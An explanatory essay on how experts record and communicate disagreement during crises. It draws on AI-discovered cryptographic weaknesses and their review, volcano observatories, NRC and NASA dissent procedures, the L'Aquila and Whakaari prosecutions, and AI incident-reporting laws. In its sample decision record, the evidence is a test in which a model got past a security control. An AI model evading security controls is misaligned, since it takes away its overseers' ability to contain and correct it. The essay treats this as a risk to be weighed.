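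Checking such a discovery can take longer than making it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how a model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. The model took about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The model's attack on HAWK, a proposed system, was much easier to check because people could run it and see whether it worked. Neither attack threatened any system in use, but Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found one that did.

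On November 16 Anthropic sent several specialists new results on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has based two important standards on it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The specialists belonged to what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group launched publicly on November 29 amid online rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption. The group lists 21 members by name, most of them university researchers, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. They serve in a personal capacity.

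The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on November 30, two weeks after its members had received the results. The group concluded that the new method is a real theoretical advance but does not currently threaten the two standards. The method needs vastly more computation to attack them than the best previously known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach.

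A theoretical advance can be useless in practice because of how mathematicians measure speed. They describe how the number of steps grows as a problem gets bigger and ignore constants. Anthropic's attack works on lattices made of several repeated blocks, each of size n. For a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(c × log₂ n)

where c is a constant that the theory leaves open. This grows much more slowly than mathematicians had expected for a problem of this kind. Both standards use blocks of size 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so the formula gives 256^(8c), which equals 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, a number that large ordinary computers can manage. If c were 16, it would take 2^1024 steps, which no computer could ever finish. The group estimated that even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer would fall far short of what the attack needs. In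 this simplified version, c would have to be more than about 16.

The standards also increase security by adding blocks rather than enlarging them. The attack's advantage appears as the blocks grow, so it matters less for the standards than the formula alone suggests.

The reviewers expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break. They advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far less effort. They also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. This advice is sensible because it works reasonably well whether or not the attack improves.

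Ryan (2026) also concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. NIST has an interest in defending its own standards, so agreement from outsiders is valuable.

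The review also had limits. The group issued one joint statement without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether its members disagreed about how soon the attack might improve. An elicitation could have asked each member how likely it was that, within five years, someone would find an attack on ML-KEM that needs less computation than the best earlier ones. Anthropic also chose who saw the results first. The reviewers could examine the attack it had found, but they had to rely on its word about unsuccessful searches, such as its report that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The group asked developers to disclose what they had tried, which systems had held up and how much effort they had spent, which would let others judge how strongly a failed search suggests that a system is secure.

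Even so, this was the most thorough outside check in any of the 2025 and 2026 AI cases described so far. Only one outside expert is known to have read Amazon's report on Fable 5, and OpenAI never identified the people who assessed Astra. This check was probably more thorough because nobody could use the attack, so Anthropic could share it safely, and because experts can check a mathematical argument without access to the model that produced it. The maturity of the field probably helped too, since many people could already check such arguments.

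### Findings that nobody outside could check

The rumours had some basis. On December 2 three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to the new standards faster. British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw "no immediate threat", according to an article in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

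Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are flaws in the mathematics itself, are unrelated to the lattice results, and do not affect the new standards. The companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They did not name the affected systems and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

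The companies had good reason to keep their methods secret, because attackers could have used published methods long before everyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. The two companies made similar discoveries independently, which makes the discoveries more credible but also suggests that others could repeat them. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States were also doing such research.

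It is harder to say whether officials and the companies should have named the affected systems. They did not, and people guessed anyway. On the day of the announcement, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), a cryptography engineer's close reading of the official advice, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda thought that RSA, another family, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and told people to assume that both were affected. Anyone deciding which systems to replace first had to choose between the two views.

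Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could have explained the danger stayed quiet. He argues that carrying out major upgrades in a panic is expensive, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak. This seems right, although confirming even a name would show attackers where to look.

The companies could have told the public more without revealing a method. A few named cryptographers could have examined the work in confidence and then published how serious they thought it was, how sure they were, and roughly how long defenders had. Anthropic had arranged something similar for its lattice results weeks before. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this while the dates of discovery are secret.

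### A delay that no incident prompted

On November 30, the day Anthropic published the lattice results, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it, he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflates the two steps by describing the six weeks as a delay to the release of the latest model. Johnson adds that Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

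Delaying the start of training, as Amodei's essay describes, probably causes less disruption than stopping later. No customer depends on the model yet, nobody has to stop a run halfway, and staff are not also trying to understand an emergency. By contrast, OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack interrupted work already under way.

However, it is harder to know when to end this kind of delay than one that follows an incident, when people can at least ask whether they have found and fixed the fault. Anthropic had no particular fault to fix, and Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Under that standard, the company judges its own work, although it has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models. If Anthropic lets them publish what they find, outsiders will have some basis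 for judging whether it resumed too early.

The delay is also in tension with the company's earlier reasoning. When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Amodei now hopes that a developer acting alone can pressure the others to follow. Both could be true, since a six-week delay gives competitors much less advantage than an open-ended pause. He would still prefer a law that let a federal body decide when a training pause is warranted, which would apply to every developer, not only those willing to go first.

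## How should disagreement among the experts be recorded?

OpenAI never said whether the experts who assessed Astra agreed with one another, and the cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results issued a single joint statement. In both cases, outsiders learned the conclusion but not how much the experts had disagreed. Volcanologists have argued about this way of advising the public since at least the 1990s.

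### One voice or several

In 1999 a committee of the International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI) advised scientists working in a volcanic crisis to speak in public "with a single scientific voice", especially about forecasts and warnings (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*). Otherwise, the committee argued, officials may delay important decisions or follow whichever scientist has the most media appeal. Public bickering also makes people distrust all scientists. Much of this had happened on Guadeloupe in 1976.

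The guidelines ask each scientist to estimate the probability of every possible outcome and give reasons, so that the team can see where its members disagree. If serious differences remain, a neutral leader or spokesperson should explain them to the public while the team collects data that could settle the matter. A visiting scientist who cannot accept the team's view should first ask the team to acknowledge the dissent publicly and present both views together. The visitor should consider speaking out alone only if the team refuses.

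Part of the advice is that every scientist who contributes to an elicitation should support its results. In the exercise at Piton de la Fournaise, scientists who had answered 90% would have had to support a pooled median of 41%. That is reasonable if supporting the result means accepting that the procedure was fair, but if it means defending the number in public, they would have to mislead people.

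Two American geologists, Geist and Garcia (2000), published a critical response, *Role of science and independent research during volcanic eruptions*. They pointed out that scientists may have "legitimate differences of interpretation", and worried that outside researchers would have to wait for an enthusiastic invitation, which could deprive the team of other expertise and views. They noted that many important observations of the mountainside's collapse at Mount St. Helens in 1980 came from people who happened to be nearby and had no connection with the official team. They also complained that the guidelines named no actual cases, so nobody could check the claims. But they agreed that outsiders shouldn't issue their own warnings, and thought that scientists who could argue their case inside the team would be less likely to take it to the press.

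The committee conceded the main point in its *Reply* (Newhall and colleagues, 2000), writing that few groups of scientists are unanimous and that officials "deserve to know this and the main points of disagreement". It still wanted a neutral person to present the differences, because in its experience public disputes quickly turn into contests of personality. It refused to name cases, saying this would start endless arguments, but assured readers that each problem had arisen at least twice. The evidence for having scientists speak with a single voice is therefore mostly the committee's own experience, which was considerable but can't be examined by anyone else.

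The reply also records a disagreement within the committee. The guidelines had recommended that agencies require proof of an invitation before paying for a scientist to visit a foreign volcano. Some members wanted to keep the word "require", while others thought it was too strong. The reply doesn't give the number of members on each side.

### What observatories do now

Volcano observatories still mostly prefer to speak publicly with one voice. Pallister, Papale and colleagues (2019), in *Volcano observatory best practices (VOBP) workshops*, summarise three meetings of staff from most of the world's observatories. They recommend that leaders seek a consensus quickly, document the data and the reasons, and then speak with a common voice. They also warn that keeping data secret can encourage conspiracy theories.

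A fourth meeting, in Mexico City in November 2019, produced more specific advice about records. In *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises*, Lowenstern, Wallace and colleagues (2022) recommend that observatories keep auditable records of the scientists' interpretations, the possible outcomes with their uncertainties, and "a summary of key divergent opinions or alternatives". Observatories should assign particular staff to keep these records, because other people will be too busy and any later review will depend on them.

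Many observatories organise their estimates with an event tree, a diagram that branches into possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. Lowenstern and colleagues list several ways to obtain the probabilities, including a group consensus, the average of a survey and a formal elicitation. After a survey, a reviewer can look at the individual answers, but a consensus leaves only one number unless somebody also notes who objected.

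Officials may not welcome a record of disagreement. Bretton, Gottsmann and Christie, in *Hazard communication by volcanologists*, observe that decision-makers under pressure often ask their advisers for certainty and a clear consensus, even though honest disagreement is foreseeable. A sensible compromise is to issue one public statement and keep a full record of individual views. The decision-maker should see that record, and the public statement should mention any disagreement large enough to change the decision.

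### What each kind of record loses

A vote is the quickest thing to record, but it doesn't show how likely each expert thinks serious harm is. Suppose six experts vote on whether to restrict a model, and each votes yes if they think the chance of serious harm is above 5%. On one panel, four experts say 4% and two say 6%. On another, four say 1% and two say 50%. Both panels vote four to two against the restriction, but the average estimate is about 4.7% on the first and 17% on the second, so the second panel's estimates should probably worry the developer much more. The vote at Whakaari on the day of the eruption had the same limitation, since a vote to keep the alert level at two does not show how likely each voter thought an eruption was.

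Other kinds of record keep more, though none keeps everything:

| What the team records | What a later reader can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | How many people supported each option | How likely each person thought the harm was, and why |
| Individual probabilities with ranges | How far apart the experts were and how sure each one was | Their reasons, and whether they all understood the question the same way |
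| Pooled curve with two peaks | That there were two camps | Who was in each camp, and why |
| Written minority opinion | The dissenters' reasoning | The doubts of anyone who did not write one |
| Evidence that would change each person's mind | What to check next | How worried each person is now |

Teams seem to record the last of these, the evidence that would change an expert's mind, least often, and it may be the most useful during a crisis. On Guadeloupe, the scientists who expected an eruption could have written down in August that they would lower their estimates if a second laboratory found no fresh glass in the ash. The prefect would then have known which test to hurry. If an expert cannot think of any evidence that would change her mind, that is also important for the decision-maker to know.

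A written minority opinion takes longer and favours people who write well. In a crisis, it's probably enough for each expert to give a probability, a range, one sentence of reasons and one sentence about what would change their estimate. This would take a few minutes and lose less information than any single method in the table.

### Should the record include names?

Experts are more likely to be candid if nobody knows which answer is theirs. An engineer who thinks the danger is 20% might write 5% if her manager will see it. But anonymity also lets people exaggerate or answer carelessly without consequences. If nobody knows who wrote 20%, nobody can ask her what she noticed, and the organisers can't track how accurate her estimates are over time.

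A developer can get some of the benefits of both anonymity and named records by identifying each expert by a letter and having somebody outside the management chain keep the list of names. The decision-maker sees the letters and can send a question to "Expert E" through the person with the list. A later investigation could obtain the names under rules that everyone knew beforehand. This works less well in small groups. If only one of five experts works on cybersecurity, her reasons will probably identify her. A developer therefore also needs a rule against punishing people for their estimates.

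### Dissent at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the safety of American nuclear plants and has a formal system for employees who disagree with it. They can raise a concern informally with managers, or use the "non-concurrence" process to object to a draft before the agency adopts it. If the agency has already taken a position, they can file a differing professional opinion. Under the rules that the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023, this works as follows:

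1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor and, if that doesn't resolve it, submits a form.
2. The programme's manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement assign the case to a senior official, usually the head of an office or region.
3. Together with the dissenter, they set up a panel of employees who know the subject.
4. The panel reviews the concern and reports its conclusions and recommendations to the senior official.
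5. The official gives the dissenter a decision with reasons, and sets dates for any further work.
6. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's chief executive or to the commissioners, depending on the office. The official who made the decision must then submit a statement on the disputed points.

The rules forbid managers and colleagues from retaliating against a dissenter. Another manager can raise the concern on the dissenter's behalf, so the dissenter doesn't have to do so publicly. The NRC keeps a file on each case and may publish it.

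The procedure is slow. The agency aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. The chief executive or the commissioners can act sooner if the concern appears to involve an immediate danger to the public. The 2023 rules also introduced a "rapid resolution process".

A dispute at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how detailed the record can be. In 2008 an employee objected to the way the agency was closing a long-running safety issue over debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. According to NRC documents, he filed his objection on October 6 and the agency accepted it the same day. On November 4 a senior official appointed three people, named in the memo *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008), to review it. The panel reported on March 19, 2009, the official decided in May, and the case had gone to appeal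 by July. The agency released these documents in 2010 in response to a freedom-of-information request, so outsiders can follow the dispute step by step.

It is harder to tell whether the system improves decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* criticises a case about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, which had asked to run for up to 62 days with an emergency generator out of service. By its account, managers chose three of the panel's members, most of whom sided with them, and only one member came from the dissenter's candidates. The Union often criticises the NRC, but its concern is reasonable whenever managers choose the people who review their decisions. Although the dissenter lost, the dissent still led to a useful review, in which the panel recorded 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approval.

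*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found few public examples of dissent channels at US agencies changing policy. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes nuclear energy, wants the NRC to handle dissents faster, give people ways to settle them without escalation, and match the effort to the issue's importance for safety.

### Formal dissent at NASA

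NASA's system is better suited to urgent decisions. It grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven crew members in 2003. The investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme, with no responsibility for its schedule or costs. NASA now has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, who report through a separate chain from the project managers and guide dissenters through the process.

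*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains the procedure for formal dissent at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. An employee who believes a decision is against NASA's interests notifies the relevant technical authority. The two sides first agree on a description of their disagreement. Each side then sets out the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them, and identifies the points in dispute. A manager decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

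NASA's earlier guidance, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, normally had the two sides write a joint memo, but in urgent cases it allowed a joint oral presentation with everyone affected in attendance. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter then received the manager's decision in writing, and the decision became part of the project's record. AI developers could easily copy this, because two people can agree within minutes on what they disagree about. Doing so may also reveal that one of them has misunderstood the question.

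The Goddard engineers also expect technical authorities to look for people who may disagree, instead of waiting for them to come forward. They use the word "churn" for a dispute that drags on because nobody files a formal dissent that would force a decision. People can also delay a project just by threatening to file one.

NASA staff use the system. Each of the three presenters had an example of a formal dissent, including one about an X-ray telescope and another about a laser instrument, but they did not explain in their slides how the disputes ended. In July 2025, according to Flying (2025), more than 280 current and former employees sent NASA's interim head a letter of formal dissent against changes that the White House wanted, and complained of a climate of fear. The dissent procedure ends with the head of the agency, so it can do little about orders from the White House.

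### What AI developers provide

The largest AI developers have ways to report broken rules, but they offer much less to an expert who simply thinks a decision is wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all explained in their 2025 safety frameworks who reviews or decides on dangerous capabilities, but none promised to record each expert's estimate or to publish internal objections.

Anthropic's framework, which the company has since revised, let staff anonymously report possible violations to the executive responsible for the policy, who had to update the board on serious cases. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations to the company's leaders, and the company promised to document the group's reasoning. Employees could ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and could report possible violations. Google DeepMind's framework assigned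 decisions to internal review bodies but set out no procedure for objections.

These channels would not have helped much with GPT-4o, because the testers who thought the model felt slightly off were not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. At the NRC, they could have formally objected before the launch, and someone would have had to answer them.

The law has a similar gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain safety staff for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe or a breach of the law. These staff can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and share reports with their directors every quarter. The European Union's existing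 whistleblower protections cover people who report breaches of its AI law from August 2026. These protections are valuable, but they are poorly suited to an employee who thinks the chance of harm is 5% when her managers think it is 1%. She may have no violation to report, and it is unclear whether 5% would count as a substantial danger.

Some employees have taken their worries to journalists. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, November 24), Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety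 requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

This is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but weak evidence of how widespread it is. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of them, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. If the companies asked their technical staff for private probabilities before each major decision and published the spread, outsiders could judge the extent of disagreement without relying on leaks.

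### A model record

A useful record can fit on one page. In the earlier example, five experts' estimates of the danger averaged 4.3%, above the 1% at which the developer would restrict the model. The developer plans to first pause the model for two days and run a test that misses one dangerous model in five.

All five experts support the pause, but the most worried one, Expert E, objects to the plan for ending it. If the test finds nothing, the developer intends to put the model back into use, because a clean result lowers a probability of 4.3% to about 0.9%. That calculation treats the average as a single estimate. If each expert updated separately, the new average would be just over 1%, still above the threshold, mostly because E's own estimate would fall only from 20% to about 5%. A second clean result from an independent test that was equally good would bring her just below 1%. The record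 might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the chance that this model, without new restrictions, will cause the $3 billion loss we have described? |
| Evidence at the time (Tuesday, 2pm) | One internal test in which the model got past a security control. Nobody has repeated it. No known harm to users. |
| Individual estimates, with 90% ranges | A: 0.1% (0.01–0.5%). B: 0.1% (0.02–1%). C: 0.5% (0.1–3%). D: 1% (0.2–5%). E: 20% (5–50%). |
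| Dissent | E supports the pause but opposes ending it after one clean test, because the test misses too much. She would accept two clean results from independent tests. |
| Decider | The head of safety, by name. A staff member outside the management chain holds the experts' names. |
| Decision and reasons | Pause for two days and run the test. Even with an imperfect test, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.08%, and all five estimates are higher. |
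| Reply to the dissent | A second test would take five more days. Staff will start preparing it now, and the decider will rule on E's objection at the review. |
| Review date | Thursday, 2pm. The model stays paused until the decider has recorded a new decision. |

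## Who answers for the call afterwards?

A written record of a decision matters most after things have gone badly, when a court, an inquiry or the public wants to know whose fault it was. Suppose the head teacher goes ahead with the sports day and lightning strikes the field. The advice was bad if a colleague misread the forecast and told her the chance of a storm was 1% when it was really 30%. The decision was bad if she heard 30% and went ahead because cancelling would annoy the parents. The communication was bad if she told the parents the field was perfectly safe, since they could otherwise have kept their children at home. Or the chance may really have been 1%, and the school was unlucky.

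Bad decisions, bad advice and bad public statements need different remedies, and they can occur in any combination. The evacuation on Guadeloupe in 1976 was probably a good decision, but some of the advice behind it was bad, and so were many of the public statements.

### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know that the decision-maker could not have foreseen the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies of it. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions, including a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision as better when they read that the man lived than when they read that he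 died, although they knew that they had all the information the doctor had. Students who were asked about it agreed that the outcome should not count.

If 100 doctors made the same decision, about 92 patients would live and eight would die. Anyone who judged the doctors by results would praise 92 of them and blame the other eight for the same choice.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias. Outcomes are still useful for evaluating someone's decisions when there are many of them. If 30 of one doctor's 100 patients died, that doctor's judgment or skill would be in doubt. The outcome of a single eruption or AI incident is much weaker evidence.

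Outcome bias can also make a bad arrangement look good. Whakaari erupted on the night of April 27, 2016, more than three years before the eruption that killed 22 people. The alert level was only 1, and a pyroclastic flow crossed ground where tour groups walked by day, but nobody was on the island. The agencies responsible met afterwards and reported that they had "robust arrangements" for responding to significant activity. Tours continued. If the volcano had erupted a few hours later, with the same warnings and rules, the agencies would probably have reached a very different conclusion.

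### What the Italian courts decided about L'Aquila

In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes worried people in L'Aquila, in central Italy. On March 31, several members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government, met there to discuss them. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television reporter that the situation looked favourable because the earthquakes were releasing energy.

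This was bad science, because an earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy. It takes about 2,800 magnitude 4 earthquakes to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck six days later and killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. Many reports described this as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Eos gives the actual charges: the seven had failed to assess the risk adequately and had falsely reassured the public. Prosecutors linked this to 29 of the deaths, arguing that these people would otherwise have left their homes after the first shocks that night. Three courts ruled on the case:

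| Court | The six scientists | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty, six years in prison each | Guilty, six years in prison |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | Acquitted | Guilty over 13 deaths and acquitted over 16, two years in prison |
| Supreme Court, November 2015 | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

The trial judge, Marco Billi, found that the risk assessment was superficial and had wrongly reassured residents, according to Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016). In his 943 pages of reasons, quoted in Physics World, he blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" that the head of Civil Protection had ordered. So even the court that convicted the scientists did so because they had assessed the risk poorly and reassured residents, not because they had failed to predict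 the earthquake.

Cartlidge (2015) reports in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* that the appeal judges called Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious" and held that the scientists bore no blame for their analysis of the risk. The judges convicted only De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured the public. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* was written before the judges published their reasons, so it could not explain why they treated the 29 deaths differently. Most likely, they found good evidence in only 13 cases that the victim had stayed indoors because of what De Bernardinis said. The Supreme Court made the acquittals and the conviction final on November 20, 2015 (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). INGV, the Italian geophysics institute, summarises the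 ruling on the six scientists as a finding that "the crime did not exist".

The final ruling therefore punished bad communication, not bad advice or a bad decision. It did not settle whether the scientists had done all they should. During the meeting, one of them, Franco Barberi, asked the others about the idea that small earthquakes reduce the danger by releasing energy, and nobody answered. According to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the prosecutor asked during the appeal, "Why didn't anyone object to this?" The defence replied that informing the public was the job of De Bernardinis and two other officials in the room. The acquittals mean that the scientists' silence was not a crime. But one sentence in the minutes rejecting the idea would have protected them far better than five years of legal argument, and might have led someone to correct the statement.

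### The prosecutions over Whakaari

New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, prosecuted 13 companies, public bodies and individuals after the eruption of December 2019. All the charges were under a health and safety law, and nobody faced a charge of manslaughter. Moore (2025), in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, lists the results:

| Defendants | Result |
|---|---|
| The national emergency agency, two tourism companies, and the three brothers who run the companies that own and lease out the island | Courts dismissed the charges |
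| Five tour and flight companies | Pleaded guilty |
| GNS Science | A court dismissed the main charge; GNS pleaded guilty to a narrower one |
| Whakaari Management, which licensed the tours | Convicted in 2023; conviction quashed in 2025 |

The charge against GNS Science, which monitored the volcano, concerned the helicopter pilots it hired to take its own staff to the island. GNS was not guilty over the eruption, although people sometimes describe it that way. Before each trip, it assessed the risk in detail and set zones that its scientists had to avoid, but it had no formal process for telling the pilots, who had to wait on the island too. The sentencing judge called this a "systemic failure" that GNS could have fixed easily and cheaply (Thomas, 2024, *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited*). GNS had made 25 such trips in 2019, but none of its staff or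 pilots were on the island on the day of the eruption.

The judge started from a fine of NZ$90,000. He took off 20% for the guilty plea and another 20% for GNS's good record and cooperation, which left NZ$54,000. Scientists and pilots had usually talked about the danger informally before or during a trip, and he counted this in GNS's favour. But nobody had recorded these talks, so he could not tell how often the pilots had learned what they needed to know.

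The companies that took tourists to the island owed much more. Inflite Charters, a flight company, was fined NZ$227,500, according to WorkSafe. White Island Tours, which carried most of the visitors, could not pay its NZ$517,000 fine and went into liquidation, though its insurance was to cover about NZ$5 million in payments to victims, Tourism Ticker reports.

Whakaari Management, the only defendant convicted after a trial, earned close to NZ$1 million a year by licensing the tours. The trial judge held that it controlled the tour site and should have commissioned its own risk assessment, at the latest after the night-time eruption of 2016. He fined it NZ$1.045 million and ordered it to pay victims NZ$4.88 million. In February 2025, Justice Moore of the High Court overturned the conviction. He held that the company had only granted access to the land and did not control the tours. He added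 that even if it had owed a duty, it could reasonably have relied on the government agencies and on two safety audits that White Island Tours had passed. He wrote that the trial judge's view of 2016 was difficult to accept "unless, of course, one takes advantage of hindsight".

Two experienced judges disagreed about what a landowner should have learned from the 2016 eruption. Justice Moore acknowledged that reasonable minds had differed. He also wrote that the 47 people on the island "should never have been there", and blamed "multiple systemic failures". A disaster can be one that people should have prevented even when a particular defendant did nothing illegal.

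### When everyone relies on someone else

Both cases support separating the adviser from the decision-maker. At L'Aquila, the final ruling blamed the official who reassured the public and not the scientists who advised him. At Whakaari, the monitoring scientists were not convicted over the tours, which they did not run. An adviser who knows somebody else will answer for the decision has less reason to adjust a probability to favour the choice she prefers.

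But Whakaari also shows how separation can fail. The landowner relied on the regional emergency group and on the audits. A tour operator relied too heavily on GNS's alert levels, according to Tourism Ticker's coverage of the inquest in September 2026. GNS had widened the zone its own staff had to avoid from 220 metres around the crater rim at the end of September 2019 to 520 metres by early December. The volcanologist Noel Procter testified that this information would have been "very useful" to the tour operators and the landowner.

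People disagreed about who could close the island. A GNS volcanologist had said that no government agency had the power to stop visitors, but a regional response plan put the controller of the Bay of Plenty emergency group in charge of any decision to restrict access. Justice Moore thought that this group, which was not among the 13 defendants, was responsible for understanding the total risk to visitors.

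The rule that scientists advise and officials decide works only if somebody is named as the decider before the crisis and knows it. The adviser should also have a duty to speak up when the decider misstates the advice in public, as De Bernardinis did. That is a smaller burden than answering for the decision itself, and an adviser can meet it with a short written correction.

The legal protection for advisers may be weaker than these cases suggest. The court that dismissed the charge against New Zealand's emergency agency distinguished between an organisation's work and the product of that work, such as a warning that other people use. Scoop's *High Court Decision* reports that the High Court has since essentially rejected this distinction in another case.

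### Does liability make advice better?

Liability may make experts more careful, or it may only make them more anxious to avoid blame. There is some evidence of both effects, but nobody seems to have measured which is larger.

The GNS case is the best example of liability encouraging care. The duty was specific, the remedy was cheap, and a consultant had recommended much the same thing after a near miss at another volcano in 2012. GNS would have been guilty even if the volcano had not erupted, although WorkSafe might then never have investigated.

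Other effects were defensive. After WorkSafe laid its charges, Whakaari Management withdrew GNS's permission to visit the island, so GNS could no longer maintain its instruments there. 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari* reports that no sensors are now working on the island and scientists depend on cameras, satellites and occasional flights. The prosecution was meant to make people safer, but it seems to have left scientists knowing less about the volcano. Herenga ā Nuku, the public agency for outdoor access, writes that some landowners elsewhere had illegally blocked public access because they misunderstood their liability, and that this appeared to get worse after the prosecution.

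After the L'Aquila convictions, many scientists warned that experts would refuse to give advice. A less obvious danger is that they would give it but exaggerate the risk. An expert who can go to prison for wrongly reassuring people, but risks only embarrassment for a false alarm, has a strong reason to say 20% when she believes 5%. The decision-maker would then act on an estimate inflated by the expert's fear of prosecution.

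Liability probably works best when it depends on whether experts took steps that people can check, such as passing on a risk assessment or keeping a record. When it depends on the result, luck can decide whether experts are punished, however careful they were.

### Reporting an AI incident

Laws on advanced AI mostly hold the developer responsible as a company, and mostly for failing to report something or breaking its own published safety rules. The most important are California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027; and the European Union's AI Act. The EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

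| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

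The American penalties are tiny for large developers. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion would risk at most $1 million for one violation in California but up to $1.5 billion in Europe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the Californian deadlines and penalty, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the three approaches.

Lawmakers weakened both American laws before they took effect. New York's legislature originally approved penalties ten times as high. According to CSIS, both bills at some stage required outside evaluation or auditing of models, but lawmakers removed the requirement. An earlier Californian bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state laws includes that requirement.

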